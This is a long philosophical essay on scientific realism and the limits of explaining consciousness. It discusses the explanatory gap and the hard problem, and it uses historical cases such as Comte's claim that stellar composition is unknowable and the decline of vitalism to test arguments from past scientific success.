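# Scientific realism and the limits of what science can explain about the mind

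## What a complete science of the mind would have to explain

Scientific realism is the view that successful scientific theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how much of the mind such theories can explain. Psychology and neuroscience already partly explain how minds learn, remember and use language. The dispute is about experience, or what it is like for a subject to see, feel or think, which philosophers also call "phenomenal consciousness". Those who expect science to explain experience one day often point out that earlier thinkers also placed the stars, life and chemical bonds beyond science, and that scientists later explained them.

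That appeal to earlier successes works only if they were real explanations. If the theory of the chemical bond were only a tool for predicting experimental results, chemists would not have explained bonding, and their work would set no precedent for explaining the mind. So the argument about the mind begins with the question of whether scientific theories in general explain things or only predict them.

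### Scientific realism and the miracle argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides the position into three commitments. The first is that the world scientists investigate exists independently of anyone's mind. The second is that claims about that world mean what they appear to mean, so a sentence about protons is true or false because of how protons are. The third is that the best theories give people knowledge of the world, including its unobservable parts. Most realists grant that even very good theories are false in some details, so they call them "roughly true". They also reserve belief for theories that have survived serious testing and were not devised merely to fit existing observations. A common test is whether the theory has correctly predicted something new.

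The main argument for realism goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who remarked in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle on any view except realism. Theories yield very accurate predictions, and engineers use them to build working devices. This would be an enormous coincidence if the theories were badly wrong about the hidden workings of things. Musgrave, in *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*, treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, as when someone hears scratching in the wall, finds the cheese gone, and concludes that there is a mouse. Because the best available explanation can be false, Musgrave concludes only that it is reasonable to believe, tentatively, that the theory is true.

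Bas van Fraassen, the best-known recent critic of realism, holds that science need only aim for theories that fit the observable facts, so we can accept a theory while believing only that those facts are as if it were true. Musgrave replies that this gives up the explanation. Rain explains why the streets are wet, but saying that everything looks as if it had rained explains nothing. Van Fraassen also argues that the success of surviving theories is no surprise, because scientists discard the ones that fail. That may explain why surviving theories succeed in general, but it leaves open why any particular theory works so well.

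A more awkward objection concerns base rates. Suppose a medical test catches every case of a disease but also comes out positive for one healthy person in ten. If ten people in a thousand have the disease, the test flags those ten and 99 of the 990 healthy people, and a positive result then means only a 9 per cent chance of being ill. Success is like the positive result and truth like the disease, and nobody knows what share of all theories is roughly true. The philosopher John Worrall replies that the miracle argument was never a calculation of this sort. Even if the objection stands, it damages the argument for science as a whole much more than the argument for any one theory. Peter Achinstein, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, holds that the case for molecules has to rest on the evidence about molecules, as it did when Jean Perrin argued for their reality in 1908.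 That seems right, and it is a reason to take the historical precedents for explaining the mind one at a time. (Antirealists also have a historical argument of their own, the pessimistic induction, which starts from the many successful theories that scientists later abandoned.)

### Naturalism and physicalism

Realism is a view about scientific theories and leaves open what minds are. Naturalism is the view that everything, including minds, belongs to one natural world that science can study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) notes that the word has no very precise meaning. In this loose sense, the great majority of contemporary philosophers would accept naturalism. Physicalism is the stronger view that everything is either physical or wholly fixed by the physical facts.

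Physicalists need not hold that each type of mental state is identical with one type of brain state. Creatures with different bodies might share a belief or a fear, so many physicalists claim only that the mental depends on the physical. On one common version, any possible situation that matches ours in every physical respect also matches it in every mental respect. Physicalism also does not require a particular way of doing research. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses that it is a claim about what exists, and a physicalist can expect psychology to always remain a separate science.

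In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts naturalism but rejects physicalism. He proposes that experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass and charge, and that basic laws connect it with physical processes. He calls this view "naturalistic dualism". It involves nothing supernatural and would give scientists laws to look for. Refuting physicalism would therefore not show that experience lies outside science. Even if physicalism were proved, people might never understand how the brain gives rise to experience.

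### Three questions about a pain

When someone steps on a nail, they jerk their foot back, cry out, limp for a day and afterwards watch where they walk. A scientist can ask what the pain does, which brain state goes with it, and why it hurts. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Pain warns of damage and makes the sufferer withdraw from its source. Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) sketches a causal explanation of these effects, in which a sharp object penetrates the skin and excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres trigger movements of avoidance. (C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that philosophers have long used as a stand-in for whatever the correct neural story is, so the example should not be read as current pain science.) This is a functional explanation, an account of how a mechanism performs a task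 or produces behaviour. "Function" here means any causal role in producing behaviour, whether or not it evolved for that purpose. Chalmers puts the problems of explaining attention, verbal report, the control of behaviour and the difference between sleep and waking in the same category. He calls them the "easy problems" because researchers know what a solution would look like, though the name is partly ironic, since he expects the details to take a century or two.

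To identify which brain state goes with pain, researchers need to find its neural correlate, the brain activity that reliably accompanies it. Finding that people are in pain when, and only when, their C-fibres fire would be valuable, but it would not tell researchers what pain is. Levine imagines aliens with a hydraulic nervous system who behave exactly as we do when hurt, but whose "D-valves" open instead of C-fibres firing. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, the aliens feel none, but if it is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves, they may be in agony. Every human case fits both hypotheses equally well. To choose between them, researchers would have to know what it is about C-fibres that makes their firing hurt.

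Levine compares the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres with the claim that heat is the motion of molecules. Before anyone knew what heat was, people knew it by its effects, such as making mercury expand and certain gases rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules produce these effects, which leaves nothing further about heat to understand. They don't explain the feeling of warmth, but Levine replies that this feeling is a sensation, so explaining it is part of the same problem about the mind. With pain, the feeling is part of what needs explaining, and nothing in the description of C-fibres seems to explain it, since the same causal story would fit a different feeling just as well. Levine calls this inability to see why a given brain process should feel as it does the explanatory gap.

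Chalmers uses the term "hard problem" for the question of why experience accompanies the brain's functions at all, and he distinguishes it from the easy problems with a test. Suppose someone grants that biologists have explained how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but complains that they have not explained how it is a gene. This person is confused, because being a gene consists in doing that job. Chalmers argues that someone who grants that neuroscientists have explained how the body detects a nail, withdraws the foot and produces a cry can still ask, without confusion, why all this hurts. Illusionists disagree. They hold that experience, as philosophers describe it, only seems to exist, and that science must explain why it seems to.

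In 1983 Levine took the explanatory gap to be a gap in understanding. He argued that it does not refute materialism, the older name for physicalism, since a person can imagine pain without C-fibres even if the two are in fact one thing. In his later work, according to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he is less confident of physicalism and leans towards a strong form of emergentism, the view that some wholes have properties that could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of their parts. Chalmers goes further. He argues that any physical process could conceivably occur without experience, so no physical account entails that experience occurs, and therefore no purely physical account explains it. The weak point is the step from what people can conceive to what the physical facts entail. If some unknown property of the brain necessitated pain, brains without pain would still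 seem conceivable.

The question may also have no further answer. Physicists measure the gravitational constant without deriving it from anything deeper, and few people object. The link between C-fibres and pain may be a fact of the same kind. Levine finds this hard to reconcile with materialism, because experience occurs only in highly organised systems, and a materialist expects unexplained facts only at the most basic level of physics. Chalmers, who is not a materialist, can accept basic laws linking physical processes to experience. He could then say when experience occurs but not why those laws hold, although he can fairly add that physicists do not explain why matter exists.

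### Three kinds of limit

People who call experience "inexplicable" may mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consciousness distinguishes three strengths of the claim that there is an explanatory gap, each corresponding to a different kind of limit on science.

Nobody can explain with present theories why C-fibre firing should hurt. Almost everyone who thinks the question is legitimate agrees, but this does not rule out a solution next year.

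In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn argues that humans can never explain how the brain gives rise to experience, because of what he calls cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it, as armadillos cannot for arithmetic. McGinn is certain that some natural property of the brain accounts for experience, and that a theory mentioning this property would be no more miraculous than an account of how the liver makes bile. But people know pain by feeling it and the brain by observing it, and he argues that they cannot grasp the property connecting the two in either way, or through any concepts built from what they feel and observe. Greater intelligence would not help if people still formed concepts in the same way.

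If something about the mind is *never explainable by any science*, no possible inquirer could explain it. McGinn leaves open whether the limit he describes is that absolute. Chalmers does not claim that experience is beyond all science, though readers sometimes think he does. He rules out a purely physical explanation, but he expects a science of experience with its own laws.

Only the weakest of these claims follows from the fact that researchers have so far failed. McGinn himself calls the long failure only suggestive. Concluding that they will never succeed requires a separate argument about human minds or the nature of experience, and such arguments have been wrong before. McGinn traces his own idea to John Locke, who thought in the seventeenth century that human ideas of matter depend too closely on perception for anyone to reach the true science of it. McGinn concedes that Locke now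 seems to have been wrong. Physicists found ways to form concepts of things that no one perceives. This gives some reason to doubt that perception and introspection limit the concepts people can form, though it doesn't prove that neuroscientists will manage something similar.

A scientific realist can accept any of these limits. Musgrave defines realism as the view that science seeks the truth "and sometimes finds it", so a realist need not expect science to explain everything. A realist can believe in atoms because of the evidence for them and still expect no theory of pain. Realism even makes such limits more plausible, as McGinn argues, because if the world does not depend on human minds, there is no guarantee that humans can understand all of it.

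### The induction from past success

The historical argument for optimism is often very brief. Discover's *The Limits of (Neuro)science* puts it in a sentence: science has explained pretty much everything else, so going on past experience it will probably explain the brain. In Dawkins and Pinker's *Is Science Killing The Soul*, the biologist Richard Dawkins hopes that the conscious mind will go the way of life, probably within a century, and is frank that this is a hunch. Set out in full, the induction from past success runs:

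1. Many phenomena once seemed to lie beyond science, and science later explained them.
2. The mind, experience included, now seems to lie beyond science in the same way, and does not differ from the earlier phenomena in any respect that matters to explaining it.
3. So science will probably explain the mind, experience included.

Chalmers grants the first premise and denies the second. He argues that the earlier puzzles all concerned the structure and observable behaviour of physical things, which a physical account can explain. He counts the jerk of the foot among these puzzles, but not the pain. He calls the induction tempting but thinks it fails. A defender of the induction can reply that people have often wrongly believed that the puzzle they faced was different in kind.

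Nine cases test the two premises. Five lie outside the philosophy of mind or on its borders: the composition of the stars, the vital force, chemical bonds, the energy of living bodies, and gravity and electromagnetism. The other four concern reasoning and language, sensation, unusual experiences, and the search for the brain basis of consciousness. In each case, it matters why people thought science could not explain the phenomenon, and whether scientists eventually explained what had puzzled people or something else that replaced it.

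## The composition of the stars

In the simplest of the nine cases, the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared a fact unknowable, and chemists and astronomers established it within thirty years. He argued in *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835) that astronomers could hope to determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, but could never study their chemical composition. Comte supported science and wanted to stop researchers from wasting effort on questions he thought they could not answer.

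Comte's reason was that we can observe the stars only by sight. He argued that a blind species, however intelligent, could have no astronomy, and that people can answer a question about the stars only if it ultimately reduces to something they can see. He thought that looking at the sky yields only two kinds of measurement, angles and elapsed times, which are enough to calculate an orbit but not to determine chemical composition. He applied the same limit to the atmospheres of the planets. Because air bends light, astronomers might learn that a planet has an atmosphere and how strongly it refracts, but never which gases it contains. He also thought that the true average temperatures of the stars would remain unknown forever.

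Comte was more careful than his later reputation suggests. He warned that anyone who tries to fix the exact limits of knowledge will almost inevitably place them too near or too far. He noted that people who know no mathematics cannot believe that anyone could measure the distance to a planet. He advised expecting an answer sooner or later if a question clearly depends on visual observation, giving the question up if it clearly requires some other kind of investigation, and suspending judgement if neither is clear. He placed the chemistry of the stars in the second group and told astronomers to give it up.

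### How light identifies an element

A prism spreads white light into a band of colours, the spectrum, in which each colour corresponds to a wavelength. Early in the nineteenth century the English chemist William Wollaston noticed and reported a few dark lines crossing the spectrum of sunlight, but did not investigate further. In 1814 Joseph Fraunhofer, a Bavarian glassmaker who was trying to improve his lenses, built an instrument for studying the lines. He found many more and labelled the most prominent with letters. According to Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, by 1823 Fraunhofer had also examined a few bright stars and found that the spectra of Sirius and Betelgeuse differ. This first evidence that starlight varies in detail from star to star was already twelve years old when Comte wrote, though nobody knew what the lines meant.

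The physicist Gustav Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen, working at Heidelberg, found how to identify elements by the light they give off. An element heated to a glowing gas gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which a prism separates into a set of bright lines unique to that element. In *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra* (1860), Kirchhoff and Bunsen turned this into a method for detecting a group of metals that includes sodium and calcium. They soon used it to discover two elements, caesium and rubidium, which they named after the colours of their lines.

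Kirchhoff also extended the method to the Sun with his law that a gas absorbs light at the same wavelengths it emits. The hot, dense layers of the Sun give off light of every colour. As this light passes outward through cooler gas, each element in the gas absorbs its own wavelengths, leaving dark lines where the same element would produce bright ones in a laboratory flame. In 1859 Kirchhoff inferred that the Sun contains sodium, because the dark lines that Fraunhofer had labelled D match the wavelengths that hot sodium emits. He later identified iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium.

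The stars were harder to study because a star is a faint point of light, and a prism spreads that light thinner still. Huggins and Miller attached a two-prism spectroscope to an 8-inch telescope at William Huggins's private observatory in London, as they describe in *On the Spectra of Some of the Fixed Stars* (1864). A cylindrical lens stretched the star's image into a short line to make its spectrum broad enough to examine. A mirror and a small prism sent light from an electric spark between pieces of a known metal through one half of the same slit as the starlight. The observer could then see the star's dark lines and the metal's bright lines together and check whether they coincided.

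Huggins and Miller measured about seventy lines in the light of the red star Aldebaran and compared them with the lines of sixteen elements. Nine elements matched, including sodium, magnesium, hydrogen, calcium and iron, and seven, including tin and lead, did not. Some of the nine matches were wrong, and Hearnshaw lists bismuth, antimony and mercury among the mistakes. Betelgeuse lacked both of the hydrogen lines that they had found in most other stars, so the Earth's atmosphere could not be producing those lines.

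All this assumed that iron in Aldebaran behaves like iron on Earth. Stanley (2010) explains in *Spectroscopy—So What?* that, until then, gravity was the only law astronomers had confirmed beyond the solar system, by watching pairs of stars orbit each other. A few sceptics, including the physicist Arthur Schuster, asked whether the spectra proved that matter is the same everywhere, since some other substance might produce similar lines.

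Some of the best evidence against this doubt came from a spectral line that matched nothing known on Earth. Norman Lockyer observed the yellow line in the Sun's outer layers in 1868 and came to suspect a new element. William Ramsay found that element, helium, in a laboratory on Earth in 1895, a predictive success of the kind that realists ask for. Still, an unmatched line did not always come from a new element. During the eclipse of 1869, the American physicist Charles Young saw a green line in the Sun's corona that fitted no known substance. According to the American Institute of Physics history *Scenes from the making of astrophysics, part 1* (2026), the line remained unexplained until 1942, when Bengt Edlén traced it to iron that had lost many of its electrons.

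### From a list of elements to amounts

By 1864, astronomers knew some of the elements in stars, but they had no reliable figures for the amount of each until the 1940s. Most of Hearnshaw's history concerns this delay.

A dark line reveals that an element is present, but the strength of the line depends on more than the number of atoms. An atom absorbs light at a given wavelength only if its electrons are in the right state, which depends on temperature and pressure. A common element can therefore leave fainter lines than a rare one. Atoms also absorb far more readily at some of their wavelengths than at others, so physicists had to measure this tendency line by line. A programme at the US National Bureau of Standards took some 25 years to cover about 39,000 lines. Once a gas has absorbed most of the light at some wavelength, extra atoms do little to strengthen the line. The strength of the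 strongest lines grows only as the square root of the number of atoms, so four times as many atoms only double it.

In 1920 the Indian physicist Meghnad Saha published a theory of how temperature and pressure determine the share of atoms that have lost an electron. Cecilia Payne, a doctoral student at Harvard, used it to estimate the relative amounts of 18 elements in the stars, and in her 1925 thesis she reported a result for hydrogen that was vastly higher than for any metal. Astronomers then assumed that the stars contained much the same mix of elements as the Earth's crust. The astronomer Henry Norris Russell, who reviewed her work, told her that it was "clearly impossible" for hydrogen to be a million times more abundant than the metals, and Payne wrote in the thesis that the figure was "almost certainly not real". Four years later Russell analysed the Sun's spectrum and also found hydrogen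 dominant. DeVorkin (2010), in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, defends Russell's caution as normal practice at the time, since Payne's conclusion was revolutionary and the theory behind it was only a few years old.

Russell's result did not settle the matter. In 1934 the German astrophysicist Albrecht Unsöld rejected it and proposed a Sun with only about 14 hydrogen atoms for every atom of metal, but his model fitted the Sun's light poorly. In 1939 Rupert Wildt suggested that hydrogen atoms carrying an extra electron might be absorbing much of the light between the spectral lines. Bengt Strömgren built this into a model of the Sun in 1940 and considered ratios of hydrogen to metals from 1,000 to 16,000. To measure a star's composition, astronomers also needed an accurate temperature, which Comte had likewise called unknowable, since an error of 100 degrees can throw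 off the estimate of the star's iron by about half.

### Where Comte's argument failed

Comte reasoned that people can learn about the stars only through light, and that light yields only angles and times. Spectroscopy is consistent with the first claim because, as UNLV's *Auguste Comte* points out, it is itself a form of visual observation. The second claim was false, and Comte gave no real argument for it. He assumed that what astronomers then did with light was all anyone could do with it.

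Hearnshaw finds Comte's error excusable, since the stars were plainly too far away to visit and Comte had evidently not read Fraunhofer. Some people who had seen the relevant evidence also missed its significance. Today in Science History's *Spectroscope Quotes* includes a speaker at the Chemical Society's jubilee in 1891. He said he had noticed before Kirchhoff that different metals give different lines, but it had never occurred to him to use the lines to identify the metals.

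Comte's own principles should have led him to suspend judgement, however. He held that we sooner or later find a way to learn about anything that acts on us, and the stars act on us through their light. He had no reason to think that astronomers had already learned all they could from that light.

In 1835, astronomers lacked an instrument that could spread starlight finely enough and a law connecting spectral lines with elements, but they already had the concept of chemical composition they needed. A chemist who wondered then whether Aldebaran contains iron would have immediately understood the answer found in 1864. Physicists later changed their account of the atom and needed quantum theory to explain why iron has its particular lines, but Kirchhoff could recognise iron without it.

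We can learn only a limited amount about the mind from the discovery of what stars contain, because that discovery is more like finding the neural correlate of pain than explaining why pain hurts. It is a good precedent against the claim that neuroscientists will never find the correlates of experience because no present method can detect them. It has much less force against Levine, who would still ask why C-fibre firing hurts even if he had a perfect record of every nerve cell in the body.

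McGinn's case for cognitive closure is closer to Comte's, because McGinn also infers a limit on what we can know from the sources of our knowledge. Comte correctly identified the source of our knowledge of the stars but underestimated what it could provide. This similarity is a reason to examine McGinn's inference closely, but not to dismiss it, since McGinn argues for it and Comte took his for granted.

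### Limits that someone has proved

Some claims of impossibility have held up. For centuries inventors tried to build a perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without fuel. Physicists now reject every such design without needing to find the faulty part, because the law of energy conservation rules them all out. Under this law, the total energy of an isolated system never changes. A machine that returns to its starting state after each cycle has as much energy as before, so any work it did must have drawn on energy from outside. This limit is only as secure as the law, which rests on evidence and not on logic alone. But an inventor could get around it only by showing that the law is false, not by designing a cleverer machine.

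In mathematics, the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit that overturned the hopes of David Hilbert, then widely regarded as the world's leading mathematician. Hilbert wanted a set of axioms for each area of mathematics from which every truth in that area could be rigorously proved. On 8 September 1930, he gave a speech in Königsberg, his home city, in which he said that Comte had tried to name an unsolvable problem and had failed because there are none. He ended with the words "We must know, we will know." The two-part essay *Comte and Hilbert* relates that the day before, Gödel, then 24, had told a conference in the same city, with almost nobody there noticing, that some true statements of arithmetic cannot be proved in the formal system of classical mathematics.

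Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that a claim about what a system can prove becomes a claim about numbers, which the system can express. He then constructed a sentence that is true exactly when the system does not prove it. If the system did prove the sentence, it would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the sentence is true and the system cannot prove it. Adding the sentence as an axiom only produces a larger system with an unprovable truth of its own. In its general form, the theorem covers every consistent system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list. Gödel also showed that no such system can prove its own consistency.

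Gödel showed that no single system can prove every truth of arithmetic. But a sentence that one system cannot prove may have a proof in a stronger one, so he did not produce a problem that no mathematician could ever solve.

In his speech, Hilbert argued by induction from past success, using the stars as his precedent, but the hope he drew from this was already lost. Comte's argument for a limit had failed, but that gave Hilbert no reason to think that every other argument for a limit would fail.

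Gödel and the physicists stated exactly what they ruled out and derived those limits from premises that others could check, whereas Comte could think of no method and concluded that there was none. Those who claim that science can never explain experience usually say they have stronger grounds than Comte had, and the nineteenth-century physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond claimed to have a proof. Does any of them derive the limit from premises that we have independent reason to accept, or is one of the premises just that nobody can yet imagine what an explanation would be like?

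## Life and the vital force

Vitalism is a family of views that living things need a special force or principle beyond physics and chemistry. Biologists gave it up, and many writers infer that the mystery of experience will disappear in the same way. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, objects that vitalists held a loose collection of claims rather than a single doctrine, and that experiments refuted only some of them.

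LaPorte lists seven vitalist claims. Three concern the body: only living tissue can produce organic chemicals, only a vital factor can regulate development, and living tissue depends on forces that occur nowhere else. Two concern the mind: consciousness and free choice are properties of an immaterial life spirit. The other two are that biology does not reduce to chemistry and physics, and that life is an emergent property. Vitalists combined these claims in different ways. In 1925, while the dispute was still going on, the philosopher C. D. Broad complained that neither the vitalists nor their opponents, the mechanists, had clearly separated the theories they were defending.

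Even a single author could use the vocabulary of vital force in two ways. *Life and the Mind in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Dyde, 2013) describes how the physiologist William Carpenter criticised colleagues in the 1830s for bringing a "vital power" into their account of reflexes. In 1850 Carpenter told the Royal Society that nervous power was the highest form of vital force, but by then he meant only the general processes by which a body keeps itself alive.

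### From urea to yeast juice

Two centuries ago most scientists thought that only living tissue could make the chemicals typical of living bodies. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made one of them, urea, by heating ammonia with a cyanate, a simple carbon compound that chemists generally classed as inorganic. In the 1840s the historian of chemistry Hermann Kopp judged that this had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic substances. Many textbooks still credit Wöhler with ending vitalism.

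Wöhler's contemporaries were harder to convince. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius concluded that urea was not a fully organic compound. He could have protected the rule against any later synthesis in the same way, but each time it would have covered fewer substances. Others worried that life might have supplied something essential, because Wöhler had obtained the cyanate from an animal's horn. Hermann Kolbe answered that worry in 1845 by making acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, from inorganic materials, and other chemists went on to make more substances. Drug companies now routinely manufacture organic compounds, though LaPorte notes that some shoppers still pay extra for "natural" vitamin C, which is the same molecule as the synthetic kind.

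Vitalists then made narrower claims. Decades after Wöhler's experiment, Louis Pasteur argued that fermentation requires living organisms. They did cause the fermentation he studied, but it could also happen without them. In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner ground up yeast, pressed out the juice and found that it still turned sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, although it contained no living cells. The fermentation was caused by enzymes, molecules that speed up particular chemical reactions. A vitalist could still have repeated the complaint about the animal's horn, since yeast had made the enzymes, but the fermentation itself took place without living cells.

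The mechanists shifted too. In the eighteenth century, vitalists held that the life spirit caused every phenomenon of life and mind, so an opponent needed only to claim that chemistry and physics could account for many of them. By the nineteenth century, an opponent had to claim that they could account for all of them. Both sides adjusted their claims as results came in, rather than defending fixed positions until one collapsed.

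LaPorte finds little here to encourage anyone hoping to explain experience. The claim about organic chemicals was hard to refute in practice, but everyone knew that making some would refute it. Chemists did not need to understand how living bodies work to do this, and Wöhler made urea without knowing how an animal makes it. The composition of the stars was a similar case, since people understood the question before anyone could answer it.

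### Driesch's sea urchins

The dispute about embryos more closely resembled the dispute about experience. In the late nineteenth century, Wilhelm Roux proposed that a fertilised egg contains hereditary determinants. Cell division distributes these among the cells, and each cell's share determines which part of the body it becomes. Roux tested this on frog eggs by killing one of the first cells formed when an egg divided. The surviving cell grew into half an embryo, which suggested that development was mechanical.

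In 1891 Hans Driesch, who became the leading vitalist of the twentieth century, tried something similar with sea urchins. After an egg had divided into two cells, he separated them instead of killing one, and each grew into a whole animal. Driesch could not see how a machine could do this, since half a machine does not rebuild the other half. He concluded that physics and chemistry determine only part of development and that an immaterial agent, which he called an entelechy, directs the rest. He believed he had grasped what any machine essentially is, and that no machine, however advanced, could develop as his urchins did.

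His conclusion was wrong. Each cell of an early embryo carries a full copy of the animal's DNA, and cells switch genes on and off partly in response to chemical signals from their neighbours. A separated cell therefore still has the DNA for a whole animal, and it no longer receives the signals that would restrict it to forming half of one. However, most biologists had rejected the entelechy well before they could explain this, so a complete explanation was evidently not what persuaded them. LaPorte cites the biologists Peter and Jean Medawar, who dismissed vitalism in 1983 but added that Driesch's lectures were a reminder of how far biologists still were from a full theory of development.

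Other vitalists, such as the French anatomist Xavier Bichat and the German chemist Justus Liebig, thought that vital forces arise from the way living matter is organised and are part of nature, like gravity, rather than immaterial. Liebig held that ordinary chemical forces carry out digestion but need a vital force to regulate them. Bichat and Liebig made an ordinary scientific mistake about which forces exist. Researchers never found vital forces, and later measurements of the energy that living bodies take in and give out made them harder to believe in.

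Garrett (2013), in *Vitalism Versus Emergent Materialism*, reports that the Second World War interrupted the debate and that people largely forgot it after the discovery of DNA's double helix.

### What biologists did not refute

Some of what vitalists believed is now respectable. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard thought that physical and chemical causes determine everything that happens in the body, but he objected to chemists and physicists who wanted to absorb physiology into their own subjects. He called his position "physical vitalism". Many biologists and philosophers hold much the same view today but don't use the name. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued in 1982 that even genetics has not become a branch of chemistry, because chemistry textbooks don't include concepts such as gene, genotype and mutation.

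Mayr can accept Chalmers's example of the gene, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* uses to illustrate how a reduction works. He can agree that genes are stretches of DNA, because the reduction starts by defining a gene by its role in heredity. That definition is biological, and the chemistry becomes relevant only after it is given. Someone who knows what genes are made of and how they work still needs biology to say which molecules count as genes.

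Vitalists also argued from consciousness, which they regarded to the end of the dispute as some of their best evidence. L. R. Wheeler was still using the argument in 1939, and both he and Driesch also appealed to free will. Biologists stopped discussing these arguments and left them to philosophers, although no discovery about enzymes, embryos or DNA had answered them. Meanwhile, people began to use "vitalism" only for the claims that had failed, which LaPorte thinks makes its collapse look more complete than it was.

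The mechanists generally did not think they had explained the mind either. According to Garrett, many early twentieth-century materialists about biology conceded that the mind was a different problem. Descartes, in the seventeenth century, similarly thought that the living body was a mechanism but the mind was not. People who now cite the defeat of vitalism as a precedent for explaining experience are going further than many of vitalism's opponents did.

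### Why the failure of vitalism might matter

The philosopher John Searle makes the optimistic argument most explicitly. He accepts that experience is real and that nobody yet understands how firing nerve cells produce it. But in a 1996 lecture that LaPorte quotes, he says, "We've been in this situation before in the history of science." People once could not see how chemistry alone could make matter alive. Biochemists gradually developed a much richer account of the mechanisms, and now it is hard to see what seemed so puzzling. Searle expects the same to happen as neuroscientists learn how the brain works.

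This is a good precedent only if people were once unable to see how any mechanism could amount to life, and learning about mechanisms resolved the difficulty. LaPorte replies that this never happened. Chemists and biologists solved the puzzles about urea, fermentation and vital forces, but those puzzles were about which processes actually occur in living things. The vitalists' puzzle about consciousness was the one that interests Searle, and learning about mechanisms did not solve it. If it had, Searle would need no analogy, because the mechanists would already have answered his question.

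I think LaPorte's argument succeeds against most of Searle's history, but it fits Driesch less comfortably.

LaPorte takes the question about embryos to be whether suitable mechanisms exist, whereas Driesch thought he could show that no possible machine would be suitable. Driesch could not conceive of a machine rebuilding a whole from a part, and he mistakenly inferred that no mechanism could do it. But rebuilding is a task, and biologists corrected him by finding out how cells perform it. Levine and Chalmers would say that the corresponding discovery about pain explains why the foot jerks back but not why pain feels the way it does.

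In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Patricia Churchland (1996) draws the more modest lesson that our present ignorance cannot show what we will never discover. She argues that when researchers know little about a subject, their failure to imagine a mechanism is a fact about their psychology. Driesch, for example, was an able experimenter with a striking result, but his inability to imagine a mechanism was still a poor guide to whether one existed. This is a reason to distrust anyone who rules out an explanation of experience merely because they cannot imagine one, though not a reason to expect that one will be found.

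The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that explaining all the functions of consciousness would explain consciousness. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, he invents a vitalist who grants that biologists can explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but complains that they have left out life itself. The vitalist claims he can imagine something that does all these things without being alive. Dennett answers that the vitalist cannot really imagine this, because there is nothing more to being alive than doing these things. He suspects that people who claim to imagine all the functions of consciousness without experience are making the same mistake.

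Dennett also invents a neuroscientist, "Crock", who reports having explained everything about vision except perception, which he leaves for later. Brain scientists once made this error, according to Dennett. They treated vision as the transmission of a picture to a screen inside the brain, where understanding it would begin, although analysis of the image starts in the retina. By postponing perception, they misdescribed the stages they thought they had explained. Dennett fears that researchers who postpone explaining experience will make the same mistake.

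The comparison supports Dennett only if functions are all there is to explain about experience, as they are about life. He defends this claim by listing what impresses him about his own consciousness, such as his delights and forebodings, his inability to hold more than a few things in mind, and the way a memory of someone's death can move him to tears. He regards each of these as a function or a disposition to perform one. He says that if they were all taken away, nothing would remain except some people's odd conviction that something would. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) later called the hard problem a chimera and urged researchers to ask instead what happens after some content becomes conscious.

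In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers finds Dennett's list of functions incomplete. The most obvious things he finds in his own mind are the felt quality of an emotion and the visual field in front of him, and Dennett gives no argument that these are functions. Even if experience disappears when the functions do, it may still be more than those functions. Chalmers borrows a comparison from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg: a colour may be nothing without its hue, but it also has brightness and saturation. He admits that his own arguments assume experience is distinct from function. He can cite informal surveys in which most people agreed that more than functions needs explaining, but these show how natural the view is and hardly show that it is true. The history of biology does not settle his disagreement with Dennett.

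### The parallels with light and heat

Paul Churchland (2011) draws a similar comparison with physics. He observes that everyone accepts that light is electromagnetic waves and water is H₂O, yet many philosophers think the felt qualities of experience can never be reduced in this way. In an earlier paper, which Chalmers discusses, Churchland imagines a nineteenth-century philosopher making the same claim about light.

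Paul Churchland imagines a philosopher who accepts everything physicists say about electromagnetic waves but complains that they have left out luminescence, the shining of light. The philosopher gives three arguments, each modeled on a well-known argument about experience. First, light is essentially visible, and people can appreciate it only from a visual point of view, which a theory of waves does not provide. Second, a blind woman named Mary might learn all the physics and still not know what light is like. Third, one can conceive of a universe with exactly our physics in which everything is dark. The philosopher's conclusion is false, since light is electromagnetic waves, so Churchland suspects that the original arguments about experience are no better. Patricia Churchland draws a parallel with heat, where someone might have insisted that the motion of molecules leaves out heat itself.

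Chalmers doubts that anyone would have found the arguments about light convincing, but his main reply is that they get whatever plausibility they have from the experience of seeing. The arguments about visibility and Mary plainly do. The dark universe, too, makes sense only if the waves travel as usual and nobody sees anything. If Churchland's philosopher means by "luminescence" something separate from what the waves do and from what it is like to see them, there is no reason to believe it exists. Chalmers answers the parallel with heat as Levine did, by saying that the theory of moving molecules leaves out only a sensation.

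Physicists could reasonably leave the look of light and the feeling of warmth for others to explain, but people who study experience cannot, because these are what they study. The parallel does expose the mistake of treating a fact about seeing as a fact about light, but correcting that mistake leaves the fact about seeing unexplained. Paul Churchland needs a case in which physicists explained how something seems to a subject, and neither light nor heat is one.

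### Was there ever a hard problem of life?

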